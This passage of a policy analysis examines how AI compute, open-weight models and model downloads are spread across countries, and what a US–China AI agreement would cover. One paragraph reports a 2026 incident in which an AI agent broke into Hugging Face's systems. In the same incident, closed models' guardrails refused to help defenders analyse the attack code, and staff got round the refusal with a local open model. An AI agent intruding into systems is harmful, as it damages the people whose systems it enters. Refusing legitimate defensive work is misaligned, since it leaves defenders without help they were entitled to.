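| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | 7.5 million | The Emirati company G42, with American operators |
| India | Google's gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam | 1.5 million | Google |
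| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips | 570,000 | The government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver |

The largest projects would add the least to what third-country developers control. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Google will own its Indian site. Both projects would considerably raise the third-country share of chips measured by location, but Google's site would add nothing to the share measured by owner. South Korea's plan is the smallest of the four, but its chips would go to Korean organisations, some of which train their own models. Five organisations would share those chips, however, and several want them for factories, cars and robots.

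Announcements also don't reliably show what will exist on a given date, because developers still need to secure electricity, financing and chips, and may quietly drop a plan. Projects in the Gulf face the added risk of conflict. Epoch judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centres worldwide, but could slow their expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

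Adding up announcements doesn't give a reliable share for 2030 either. The Federal Reserve analysis charts planned clusters through 2030 but omits China for lack of information, so its total isn't global. It also counts smaller undated projects in its 2030 figure, whether or not anyone expects to finish them by then.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates from past growth trends instead. If they continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. In January 2026, all the world's AI chips together needed a little over 10 gigawatts. The Abu Dhabi campus, at full size, would have just over half the power of that machine. The forecast assumes that investors will keep paying for ever larger clusters and that power companies can supply them. Either assumption could fail well before 2030.

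Suppose third countries keep receiving 12 per cent of new AI compute, as they probably did in early 2026, and the world's stock doubles every year, somewhat more slowly than now. Their share of the stock would fall from 18 per cent in mid-2026 to 15 per cent a year later and just over 12 per cent by mid-2030, but they would then have about 11 times as much computing power as in mid-2026.

The weakest assumption is probably that the 12 per cent stays constant. The American share of new compute has risen quickly since 2024, and if it keeps rising, third countries will have a smaller share. Completing the Abu Dhabi campus early would raise their share by location, though American companies would run much of the added capacity.

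## Measuring open-weight releases, downloads and copies held abroad

Chips in third countries can run open-weight models trained elsewhere, so the share of models these countries produce has to be measured separately from the models they hold. Models from third-country developers account for less than a tenth of downloads by most counts, but anyone in these countries with a few good servers can run almost any of the best open models.

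Most of the evidence on production comes from Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of AI models. Developers upload weights to it, and users download them, adapt them and often upload the results. Three studies have broken down the library's downloads by country. Their estimates differ widely for China and the United States, and rather less for other countries.

### Three counts of one library

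Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and leave out image generators. By March 2026, users had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times since November 2023. European developers had 163 million of the downloads, or 8 per cent. A year earlier they had 65 million of 339 million, or 19 per cent. (Lambert and Brand also give a total of over 3 billion for the tracked models and do not explain the difference, so their shares are safer to use than their totals.)

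These totals are cumulative, so models that were popular in 2023 still raise the European figure. Subtracting the earlier total from the later one shows that European models received just under 6 per cent of downloads in the year between. The European total still grew 2.5-fold, but the Chinese total grew almost twelvefold.

The change in derivatives was even larger. Lambert and Brand identify a derivative by a tag in which its uploader names the parent model, and they exclude copies that have only been repackaged. In January 2024, 58 per cent of new derivatives had a European parent, usually one of Mistral's early models. By February 2026 only 4 per cent did, while 70 per cent had a Chinese parent. Because the count classifies derivatives by the nationality of the parent, a version of Alibaba's Qwen fine-tuned by a Korean hospital counts as Chinese. The 4 per cent figure therefore does not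 measure how much adaptation takes place in third countries.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators and speech recognisers, from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, and for most results it counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Under these stricter rules, the 851,000 models have 2.2 billion downloads, barely more than Lambert and Brand count for 1,500 models.

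Two country tables from this project give very different download shares. The table in the paper covers models created between August 2024 and August 2025 and gives China 17.1 per cent of downloads, the United States 15.8 per cent and the six third countries it names a combined 8.8 per cent. The table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covers downloads in 2025 and gives China 44.2 per cent, the United States 27.9 per cent and six named third countries a combined 6.5 per cent.

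The difference probably comes from how the two tables count downloads. In The Decoder's table, China alone has 2.7 billion downloads, more than the paper's five-year total for all countries, so that table can't use the stricter rule of one download per user per day. Longpre and colleagues warn that their public dashboard relies on cruder public data than the paper does. The tables may also treat repackaged models differently. The project sometimes credits a download to the original model's developer, which would move many downloads from hobbyists to Alibaba or Meta.

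The third study, Hugging Face's own review (2026), found that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year. The corresponding figure for American models, 36.5 per cent for February 2025 to February 2026, comes from *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary on the aggregator daily.dev.

| Count | China | United States | Named third countries | No country assigned |
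|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, running total to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | 8% (Europe only) | none |
| Lambert and Brand, the last year of that total | 62% | 32% | 6% (Europe only) | none |
| Longpre and colleagues, table in the paper | 17% | 16% | 9% | 58% |
| Longpre and colleagues, table in The Decoder | 44% | 28% | 6.5% | 21% |
| Hugging Face, year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 22.5% for both columns together | |

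Lambert and Brand put China's share 21 percentage points higher than Hugging Face does for nearly the same 12-month period. They leave out hobbyists and repackagers, which makes the total smaller and each large company's share of it larger.

### Why the other 22.5 per cent is not a third-country share

Subtracting the Chinese and American shares from 100 gives the rest of the world's share of chips, because every chip is in some country, but not its share of downloads. The 22.5 per cent left over in Hugging Face's figures includes individual users and online groups with no clear home country, and these account for about half of all downloads in the library's history.

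Individual users are hard to sort by country. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that the project assigned them no country, to protect their privacy. They surely include people both inside and outside the United States and China.

Much of the work in the "international" group isn't original either. One account that repackages models for LM Studio, a program for running them on ordinary computers, has 16.4 per cent of all downloads in the paper's table and about two-thirds of those in the group. People who download from it mostly want the underlying model, which often comes from a large American or Chinese company.

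In the paper's table, named third countries make up 13 per cent of everything that is neither Chinese nor American, and in The Decoder's they make up 23 per cent. Applying those proportions to the 22.5 per cent suggests that third countries account for roughly 3 to 5 percentage points of it. This estimate assumes that all three datasets have a similar mix of users, which may be wrong.

Excluding downloads not assigned to a country gives a much higher figure. Third countries then account for 21 per cent of the remainder in the paper's table but 8 per cent in The Decoder's. Some claims of a fifth may come from this calculation. It is defensible, but it assumes that hobbyists are spread across countries in the same way as companies.

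### What people actually download

Even the paper's 8.8 per cent third-country share has little to do with frontier AI. Britain supplies 3.6 points of it, the same share as a developer listed as "stable-diffusion". Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, account for 3.5 of those points. India supplies another 3.4 points, the same share as an account called strangerzonehf. If the matching figures mean that each country's share comes from that one developer, the two developers make up four-fifths of the third-country share, and neither has a leading language model. France, home of Mistral, has 1.0 per cent.

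Small models are downloaded more than large ones because they run on cheap hardware. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among models that declare a size, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1 per cent. A developer can therefore have a large share of downloads without having a model near the frontier.

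Software also inflates the counts. Lambert and Brand count every request to Hugging Face for a model file as a download, including requests from programs that fetch a model each time their automated tests run. The counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy is counted only once.

The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, more than all the Chinese language models in Lambert and Brand's data combined had received by March. The project behind it, Sentence Transformers, began at a German university, and Hugging Face now runs it. In a raw download count, whether this model is counted as German, French or American could affect national totals more than everything Mistral has released.

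Lambert and Brand's figure for the third-country share is too low because it omits developers such as Cohere, LG and the Emirati laboratories. But to raise the share from 8 to 15 per cent, the missing developers would need about 168 million downloads, slightly more than the combined total of Mistral and Hugging Face, the two European developers on the list.

Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists of the most downloaded models in each size class allow a fairer comparison, between models of similar size. Four of the top ten models with 100 to 250 billion parameters are French, and they account for 27 per cent of that group's downloads. Every model in the top ten above 250 billion parameters comes from a Chinese company or Meta.

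Past success with mid-sized models has not carried over to the largest ones. All the French models on these lists date from 2024 or earlier, so their downloads reflect Mistral's position two years ago.

### The best open models by country

Ranking by capability avoids most of these problems. Of the ten highest-scoring open models in a late October 2026 listing, eight were Chinese, one was French and one was American. Third countries' share of the list, one in ten, is close to their share of downloads, but here it consists of one strong model instead of many small or old ones.

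Other evidence fits this ranking. Lambert and Brand found that on Arena, where people compare answers blind, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 and China kept the lead through January 2026. Open models from four Chinese companies ranked ahead of the October preview of France's Mistral Large 4, so it was fifth at best, and the finished version is unlikely to have ranked much higher.

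South Korea's Motif 3 is surprisingly absent from the October list, given that Kan and colleagues ranked it above every other open model from outside China. Either an American model has passed it since its release in July, or whoever made the list did not test it. Because the list has only ten places, one such omission would halve the measured third-country share.

The American entry may also depend partly on Chinese models. Hugging Face published a second review in August 2026, and according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), most American open releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models. These releases would count as Chinese if they were classified by the origin of their weights.

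### How far open models trail closed ones

Possession of near-frontier capability depends on how far the best open model trails the best closed one, regardless of which country released the open model. A ministry in Nairobi can download a Chinese model as easily as a French one.

Epoch AI put this lag at three months on average, using data up to October 2025. That is about 7 points on its capability index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By early 2026, Epoch's figure was about four months.

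Individual releases vary around the average. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, scored 132.3 in that edition of the index, and OpenAI's o1-preview had passed that level three and a half months earlier. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of its R1 model was more than five months behind o1. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five weeks behind when it came out in July 2026, although that figure comes from a different index.

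In the same data, a third country was competitive as recently as November 2024, when Mistral released an updated Mistral Large 2. The model scored 128.5, slightly above Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 128.1, and was five months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3 beat it by almost four points the next month.

Four months is shorter than the six to eleven months estimated for Mistral Large 4, the best model that a third country has trained. The two figures come from different indices and methods, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the first is certain to be shorter, because people in third countries can hold everyone's open models, including Mistral's.

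### The hardware that the largest models need

According to theCUBE Research, the biggest Chinese open release of each month from January to July 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the biggest American open release had fewer than 130 billion.

Running such a model first requires enough memory to hold its weights. Most of these models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters to process each piece of text. This greatly reduces computation, but the machine must still hold all the weights in memory.

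Users can shrink a model by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Training usually produces weights of 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantising to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter, at some cost in quality. For a model with 2.78 trillion parameters, the sums are:

- **16 bits:** 2.78 × 10¹² × 2 bytes ≈ 5.6 terabytes
- **8 bits:** 2.78 × 10¹² × 1 byte ≈ 2.8 terabytes
- **4 bits:** 2.78 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes ≈ 1.4 terabytes

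An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640. The table gives the smallest number of such servers that can hold each model's weights. Running a model also takes some memory for the text it is processing.

| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.78 trillion (largest Chinese release, January to July 2026) | 9 servers | 5 servers | 3 servers |
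| 1.05 trillion (Mistral Large 4) | 4 servers | 2 servers | 1 server |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 3 servers | 2 servers | 1 server |
| 120 billion (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) | 1 server | 1 server | 1 server |

Five servers contain 40 H100s and cost $1.6 million, at $40,000 per H100 including its share of the server. A large university, a bank or almost any government could pay that. Training the early-2025 model in the previous section needed 160,000 H100s for 90 days, about 4,000 times as many chips as holding one of the largest open models.

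Hobbyists run models with less hardware. The AI Wire reports that versions of models with up to roughly 2.8 trillion parameters are now available for llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary hardware. A model that size would run very slowly on a machine without enough fast memory, but it could still be used.

A country that holds a copy of a model still needs thousands of chips to serve it to millions of people, and agents that work for hours on a task use far more computation than a chatbot. A country with few chips might hold an excellent model but be able to give it only to a few hundred researchers. That limit matters a good deal to a government worried about economic competition, but much less to one worried about a single dangerous user.

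Countries that hold open weights also still depend partly on foreign hardware. Developers have optimised most open models for Nvidia's chips, as Hugging Face notes, so a country that holds Chinese weights usually runs them on American hardware. If the United States stopped sales, existing chips would keep working, but their owner could not easily replace or add to them.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

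A copy of the weights works without any connection to the developer, and the developer has no list of who has copies. The developer can withdraw the licence, which matters to companies concerned about legal risk but matters little to criminals or hostile governments.

Deleting the original release of a model does little to take it out of circulation. In August 2024 the American company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face account, but other users still had the files and uploaded them again. The table in *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks two of these copies second and fifth by downloads among models created in the following year. These two copies also make up nearly all of Britain's share.

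Popular language models have spread much further. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, of which Alibaba's own team published only 54. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August review, reports that Qwen had 151,448 derivatives by the summer of 2026 and Google's models had 82,506, counting fine-tuned versions and other adaptations as well. Almost all of the Qwen derivatives would stay online if Alibaba closed its account.

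A government could do more than a developer to withdraw a released model. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York, so the US government could order it to take down every copy of a model it hosts. That would stop casual users, but it would not affect copies on ModelScope, a rival library, or on private disks, and people who already had the files could still share them.

No one knows how many copies of open-weight models exist in each country. The download shares above are grouped by the developer's country, not the user's, and downloads are a poor measure of how many copies exist. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026. If one in a thousand of those downloads led to a lasting copy, there would be about 25,000 copies, far too many for anyone to track down.

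A 2026 incident at Hugging Face shows why possessing a model matters. After an AI agent broke into the company's systems, staff tried to use leading closed models to analyse the captured attack code, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. The team finished the job with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines, according to The AI Wire. The absence of that restriction helped the defenders, but it would also have helped an attacker with the same file.

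### If China kept its best models closed

The four-month lag depends on companies that may stop releasing open-weight models. China may keep its most capable models closed, according to some reports, but these don't establish that Beijing has settled on such a policy, and Chinese companies released very large open models throughout the first seven months of 2026. Still, companies could change course quickly. Baidu and MiniMax favoured closed models until 2025, then switched to open releases, and they could switch back.

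If Chinese open-weight releases stopped altogether, existing copies would stay in use, but the lag would grow by a month every month as long as the frontier kept advancing. If the lag was four months when releases stopped, the best Chinese model that anyone outside China could hold would be 16 months behind a year later.

Other developers would limit the damage. If their lag were similar to Mistral Large 4's, a French, Korean or American release would soon be the best open model available. The models that third countries hold would then depend on what those developers chose to publish. Some developers might struggle to fill the gap, because many large American open models are based on Chinese ones.

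A partial closure seems more likely than a complete one, because open models bring their developers customers for paid services. Alibaba has already tried partial closure. From January 2025 it sold access to Qwen2.5-Max, which scored 132.5 on Epoch's index, without publishing the weights. Three months later it published Qwen3-235B, which scored 135.5. If Chinese companies held back only their newest flagships and released something as good soon afterwards, the lag might rise from four months to about seven. A government order against publishing any model above a fixed capability level would be much more serious, because the best open Chinese model would stay at that level while the frontier moved on.

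## Working out how much a US–China agreement would cover

Beijing might also order Chinese companies to keep their best models closed as part of a deal with Washington. Developers in every other country would still be free to publish theirs. A deal on training, the pace of development or incidents would also exclude those developers, but in some cases their exclusion would matter much less.

### From share to coverage

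To estimate coverage, an analyst starts with the combined American and Chinese share, adds anything elsewhere that either government can legally control, and subtracts anything the agreement exempts.

American and Chinese developers made 30 of the 33 models known by mid-2025 on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement that bound all of those American and Chinese developers would have covered 91 per cent of the models, 83 per cent of the developers on the list and about 97 per cent of the estimated training compute. An exemption for military work would lower all three figures by an unknown amount, since armed forces seldom disclose their training runs.

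For chips, legal control matters more. About 82 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and China. American companies own some of the remaining 18 per cent, and an American commitment could bind them abroad. If they owned a third of that 18 per cent, which is only a guess, the agreement would cover 88 per cent of the total.

The value of high coverage depends on whether the harm is cumulative. Harm from greenhouse gases is, so a treaty that covers 91 per cent of emissions deals with most of the problem. But if the danger is one very capable model, an agreement that covers 91 per cent of developers could fail because of a single company outside it. In that case, it is more useful to know what the most capable developer outside the agreement could do, and how soon.

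### What four kinds of agreement would leave out

| Agreement | Measure that matters | Who is left out | Could one outsider defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest training runs | The largest run that anyone in a third country could carry out | Owners and renters of large clusters | Yes, if the aim is that nobody trains above the cap |
| Limit on releasing open weights | The capability of the best open model from a third country | Mistral, Motif, LG, MBZUAI and others | Yes |
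| Slowdown at the frontier | The best outside developer's lag and speed | The same developers, and any new ones | Yes, after a delay |
| Incident channel | Where serious incidents start and whom they affect | Other governments and their developers | No |

No known model from a third country had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, so a US–China cap at that level would have missed none, but somebody could still exceed it later. Under the assumptions of the earlier chip example (90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed), a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s. Buying them with their servers would cost about $1.3 billion, and renting them would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Quite a few governments and companies could pay that.

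Finding enough chips in one place would be harder. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. They know of no major concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea, Australia or Italy. Only a few outsiders could exceed a cap soon, and other governments would probably notice the attempt.

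A French training run above the compute cap would do little harm to a US–China agreement meant only to stop the two countries racing each other, but it would defeat one meant to stop anyone from training such a model. Like any compute threshold, the cap would also become less effective over time, even if everyone obeyed it.

A single outsider could defeat a limit on open weights more easily than any of the other three limits, because anyone can download a model once it is released. Third-country developers' small share of downloads is therefore a poor guide to what the limit would achieve. If American and Chinese companies stopped releasing open weights, the best new open model might come from Mistral, whose Large 4 is an estimated six to eleven months behind the frontier. The best open models are now about four months behind the frontier. On these rough figures, the limit would delay the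 open release of a given capability by two to seven months. The delay could grow because some third-country developers build on Chinese models and would get no new ones.

An incident channel can be useful with only two members. The Indian Express opinion article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* calls it the most feasible kind of cooperation, because neither country wants an accident or a wrongly attributed cyberattack to escalate. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack an American power company, officials in Washington might suspect Beijing. A quick call between the two governments could ease tensions even if the third country took no part, but they might need that country's help to get records from the data centre involved.

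The channel has more immediate problems than its membership. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency notification mechanism in September, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, points out that the mechanism also lacks an agreed definition of an incident, unlike the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963.

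### How long a slowdown would last

A slowdown buys time, and the amount depends on how fast the best outside developer catches up:

time to catch up = capability gap / (outsider's yearly progress − leaders' yearly progress)

If both powers stop at today's level, the time the best outsider needs to catch up is the gap divided by its yearly progress. Suppose the frontier has been rising by 12 index points a year and the outsider is 12 points behind, a lag of one year. It would reach today's level in 12 months if it kept gaining 12 points a year, or in 24 months if its progress fell to 6 points a year.

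The table extends the example to cases where the outsider speeds up or the leaders slow down without stopping. All the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Outsider's speed | Leaders stop | Leaders continue at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half its old speed | 24 months | Never catches up |
| Unchanged | 12 months | 24 months |
| One and a half times its old speed | 8 months | 12 months |

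If the lag is six to eleven months, as estimated for Mistral Large 4, rather than one year, the delay is six to eleven months at unchanged speed and 12 to 22 months at half speed. The real delay could be somewhat longer because capability improves with each release rather than continuously, so a developer that finishes one large model a year may not pass the old frontier until its next model.

It could also be shorter. A developer in Paris or Seoul could take the best Chinese open model, which is perhaps four months behind the frontier, and continue training it. The developer would then have four months to make up instead of six to eleven. But it probably could not improve a borrowed model as fast as the leaders improved their own, because it would not have the original training data or the team that built the model.

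In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so he thinks the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Suppose the deal let China reach the American level before stopping. If China were seven months behind, its average lag since 2023, and the best outsider were 12 months behind, the two powers would share the frontier alone for only five months. President Trump has put the American lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the best outsider in this example would reach the American level at about the same time as China.

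### Why outside developers might slow down

Developers outside the United States and China owe much of their progress to those countries' open weights, research and model outputs, and nearly all need chips that American companies design. Model outputs help through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) call this kind of efficient imitation "fast following" and say it lets middle powers stay about a year behind the frontier. Middle powers are countries such as France, India and Britain, which have money and capable governments but can't build frontier AI alone. Winter-Levy and Leicht are unsure how long fast following will remain possible. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes a related "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models have repeatedly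 closed most of the distance to the frontier within months.

If the leaders stopped, outsiders would have no new work from them to imitate, but would still have the existing weights and papers. They could also keep distilling from American models as long as American companies kept selling access. Matching today's frontier should be easier if it stops advancing. An outsider might therefore approach it at close to its old speed, then slow down once there was nobody ahead to learn from.

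For this reason, 12 months seems more realistic than 24 in this example, unless the two powers also cut off chips or access to their models. The slower speed is more plausible for progress beyond today's level. Nobody can put a firm number on either speed, because developers rarely disclose how much they gain from distillation or from other people's research.

### Why they might speed up

A halt would also give talented people and investors a reason to go elsewhere. The United States and China employ 70 per cent of the world's top machine-learning researchers, according to Winter-Levy and Leicht. Some of those researchers would want to continue frontier work, even if they had to change employer or country.

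Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. If 5 per cent of that moved to third countries, it would buy about 670,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example needed. This assumes that each H100 costs $40,000 with its share of the server, and that chips and related equipment take about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, as they typically do.

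These chips would need data centres to run in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, without allowing for war in the region, 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In the example, an outsider at unchanged speed would reach today's frontier in 12 months, before any of these new data centres opened. To go faster in the first year or two, an outsider would have to use existing data centres, perhaps ones that American or Chinese tenants no longer needed for training.

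Investors do seem likely to respond to delay. The same researchers built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, and the United States ranked second, after the Emirates. When they added a year to American construction times, the United States fell to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But they were modelling ordinary building delays, not an AI agreement. American data centres could still earn money during a halt by running existing models, so investors would have less reason to leave than this ranking suggests.

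Customers would matter most after an outsider overtook the leaders. A bank or software company that wanted the best model would then have to buy it abroad, and its payments would help fund the outsider's next model, much as sales now help American companies pay for more computing power.

AI that does AI research could make it much more serious if an outsider overtook the United States and China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes no international coordination, argues that once AI has automated most of the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. By the same argument, if the two powers halted, an outsider that reached their level and kept going could turn a small lead into a large one before they restarted.

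### Control over chips and cloud services

One reply is that Washington can slow outsiders by restricting their access to computing power. It could refuse licences for new chips and order American cloud companies to stop renting out machines for large training runs. It already limits chip sales to China. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that companies there can buy with a licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

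Applying such limits to Britain or Japan would be a much bigger political step, but the United States has used technology as leverage over allies before. Winter-Levy and Leicht mention a technology deal with Britain that Washington reportedly suspended in December 2025 over food standards.

Third countries had about 3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. An embargo would quickly stop that stock from growing but could take years to shrink it, because owners usually replace chips and servers every three to six years. In the slowdown example, the outsider catches up within two years.

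China would also have to restrict exports, or Huawei could gradually take the customers that Nvidia lost. Both powers would depend on third countries to enforce the controls. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that every advanced chip factory needs continuing access to machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that the United States cannot quickly build its own. The Netherlands and Taiwan would therefore have some say in the policy even if neither signed the agreement.

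### Whether two governments are enough

The case for a two-party deal begins with the size of the American and Chinese lead in AI. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article and a rather weak source, Trump told reporters in November that the United States was first and China second, and suggested that nobody else was close. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* describes middle powers as countries that "do not control whether and how AI gets built". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) similarly predicts that once the two powers have chosen a path, they may leave others little room to choose their own.

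People in this debate often say that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's computing power. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses this figure in his article with Leicht, but the article gives no method for it. The figure matches the data on large computing clusters. The two countries' shares of these add up to about 90 per cent in both the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* and Winter-Levy's later paper with Phillips-Robins and Tawil.

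Other ways of counting give lower totals. Epoch's customs-based estimate is about 82 per cent. According to another article in Foreign Affairs, American companies control roughly 70 per cent of AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, or about 80 per cent together. So 90 per cent is a fair figure for the large clusters that researchers have identified, but probably too high for all AI chips.

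Winter-Levy also doesn't use the figure to argue that a bilateral deal would be enough. He and Leicht worry in their article that most countries will depend on Washington and Beijing for access to AI. In the later paper, he and his co-authors argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power could have real influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that computing power off.

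The case for including other countries is that a two-party deal lacks wider checks. According to the Tribune's opinion article, a bilateral channel may reduce the risk of miscalculation but "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". The alternative it describes is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a declaration launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The first signatories were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and the Emirates.

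They want mandatory testing of frontier models with outside review, and they want governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also suggest that the UN consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set standards and check compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed. Without them, the proposal would bind almost none of the developers now at the frontier, so it would cover far less than a US–China deal. It would be more useful if the two powers joined it, or as a way to bring in developers that their own deal had missed.

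Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a different kind of coalition, in which the United States and other democracies build AI infrastructure together and stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Members would also share safety research and common standards for reporting incidents. They say they want to shift relative progress, not speed up the overall build-out. If the coalition succeeded, it would still put more chips in third countries, and a later US–China deal on training would cover less unless those countries joined it.

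A sensible compromise might be to start with two governments and have terms ready for the others. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a post on the newsletter Sinocism by a writer who signs as Bill, roughly does this. It proposes quarterly meetings, preferably in Switzerland, and the "eventual multilateralization of successful norms". Bill says he created it with Astra, an AI model. Extending norms later may be fine for an incident channel, which works with two members, but a slowdown could fail before its norms were extended to other countries.

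Environmental law offers a firmer way to treat countries that stay out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. This gave governments a reason to sign, and eventually every UN member did. An AI agreement could similarly reserve advanced chips for members. But buyers of refrigerants could switch to substitutes, while a country might feel that giving up frontier AI was a much greater sacrifice.

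### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States is meanwhile organising its own group. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and AI.

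According to VOA, the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI depends on. They plan five working groups, on subjects including AI adoption, security and "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. None of the reported terms limits the training or release of models.

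The declaration could still affect coverage, because smuggled chips and secretly rented clusters are among the hardest things for a US–China agreement to reach. Singapore's signature matters because of its place in the chip trade. The declaration's effect depends largely on what the working groups do. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have called the initiative non-binding and unfocused, although he thinks well of its potential.

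China is not in the group. When asked about the declaration, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Before Washington could use the group to enforce a joint agreement with Beijing, it would have to persuade the Chinese government that the controls were not mainly meant for use against China.

The signatories also exclude the home countries of some of the most important developers. South Korea, the Emirates and Japan signed, but France, where Mistral is based, and Canada, where Cohere is based, did not. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Dutch membership would help with control over chipmaking machines, but France was not among the expected signatories.
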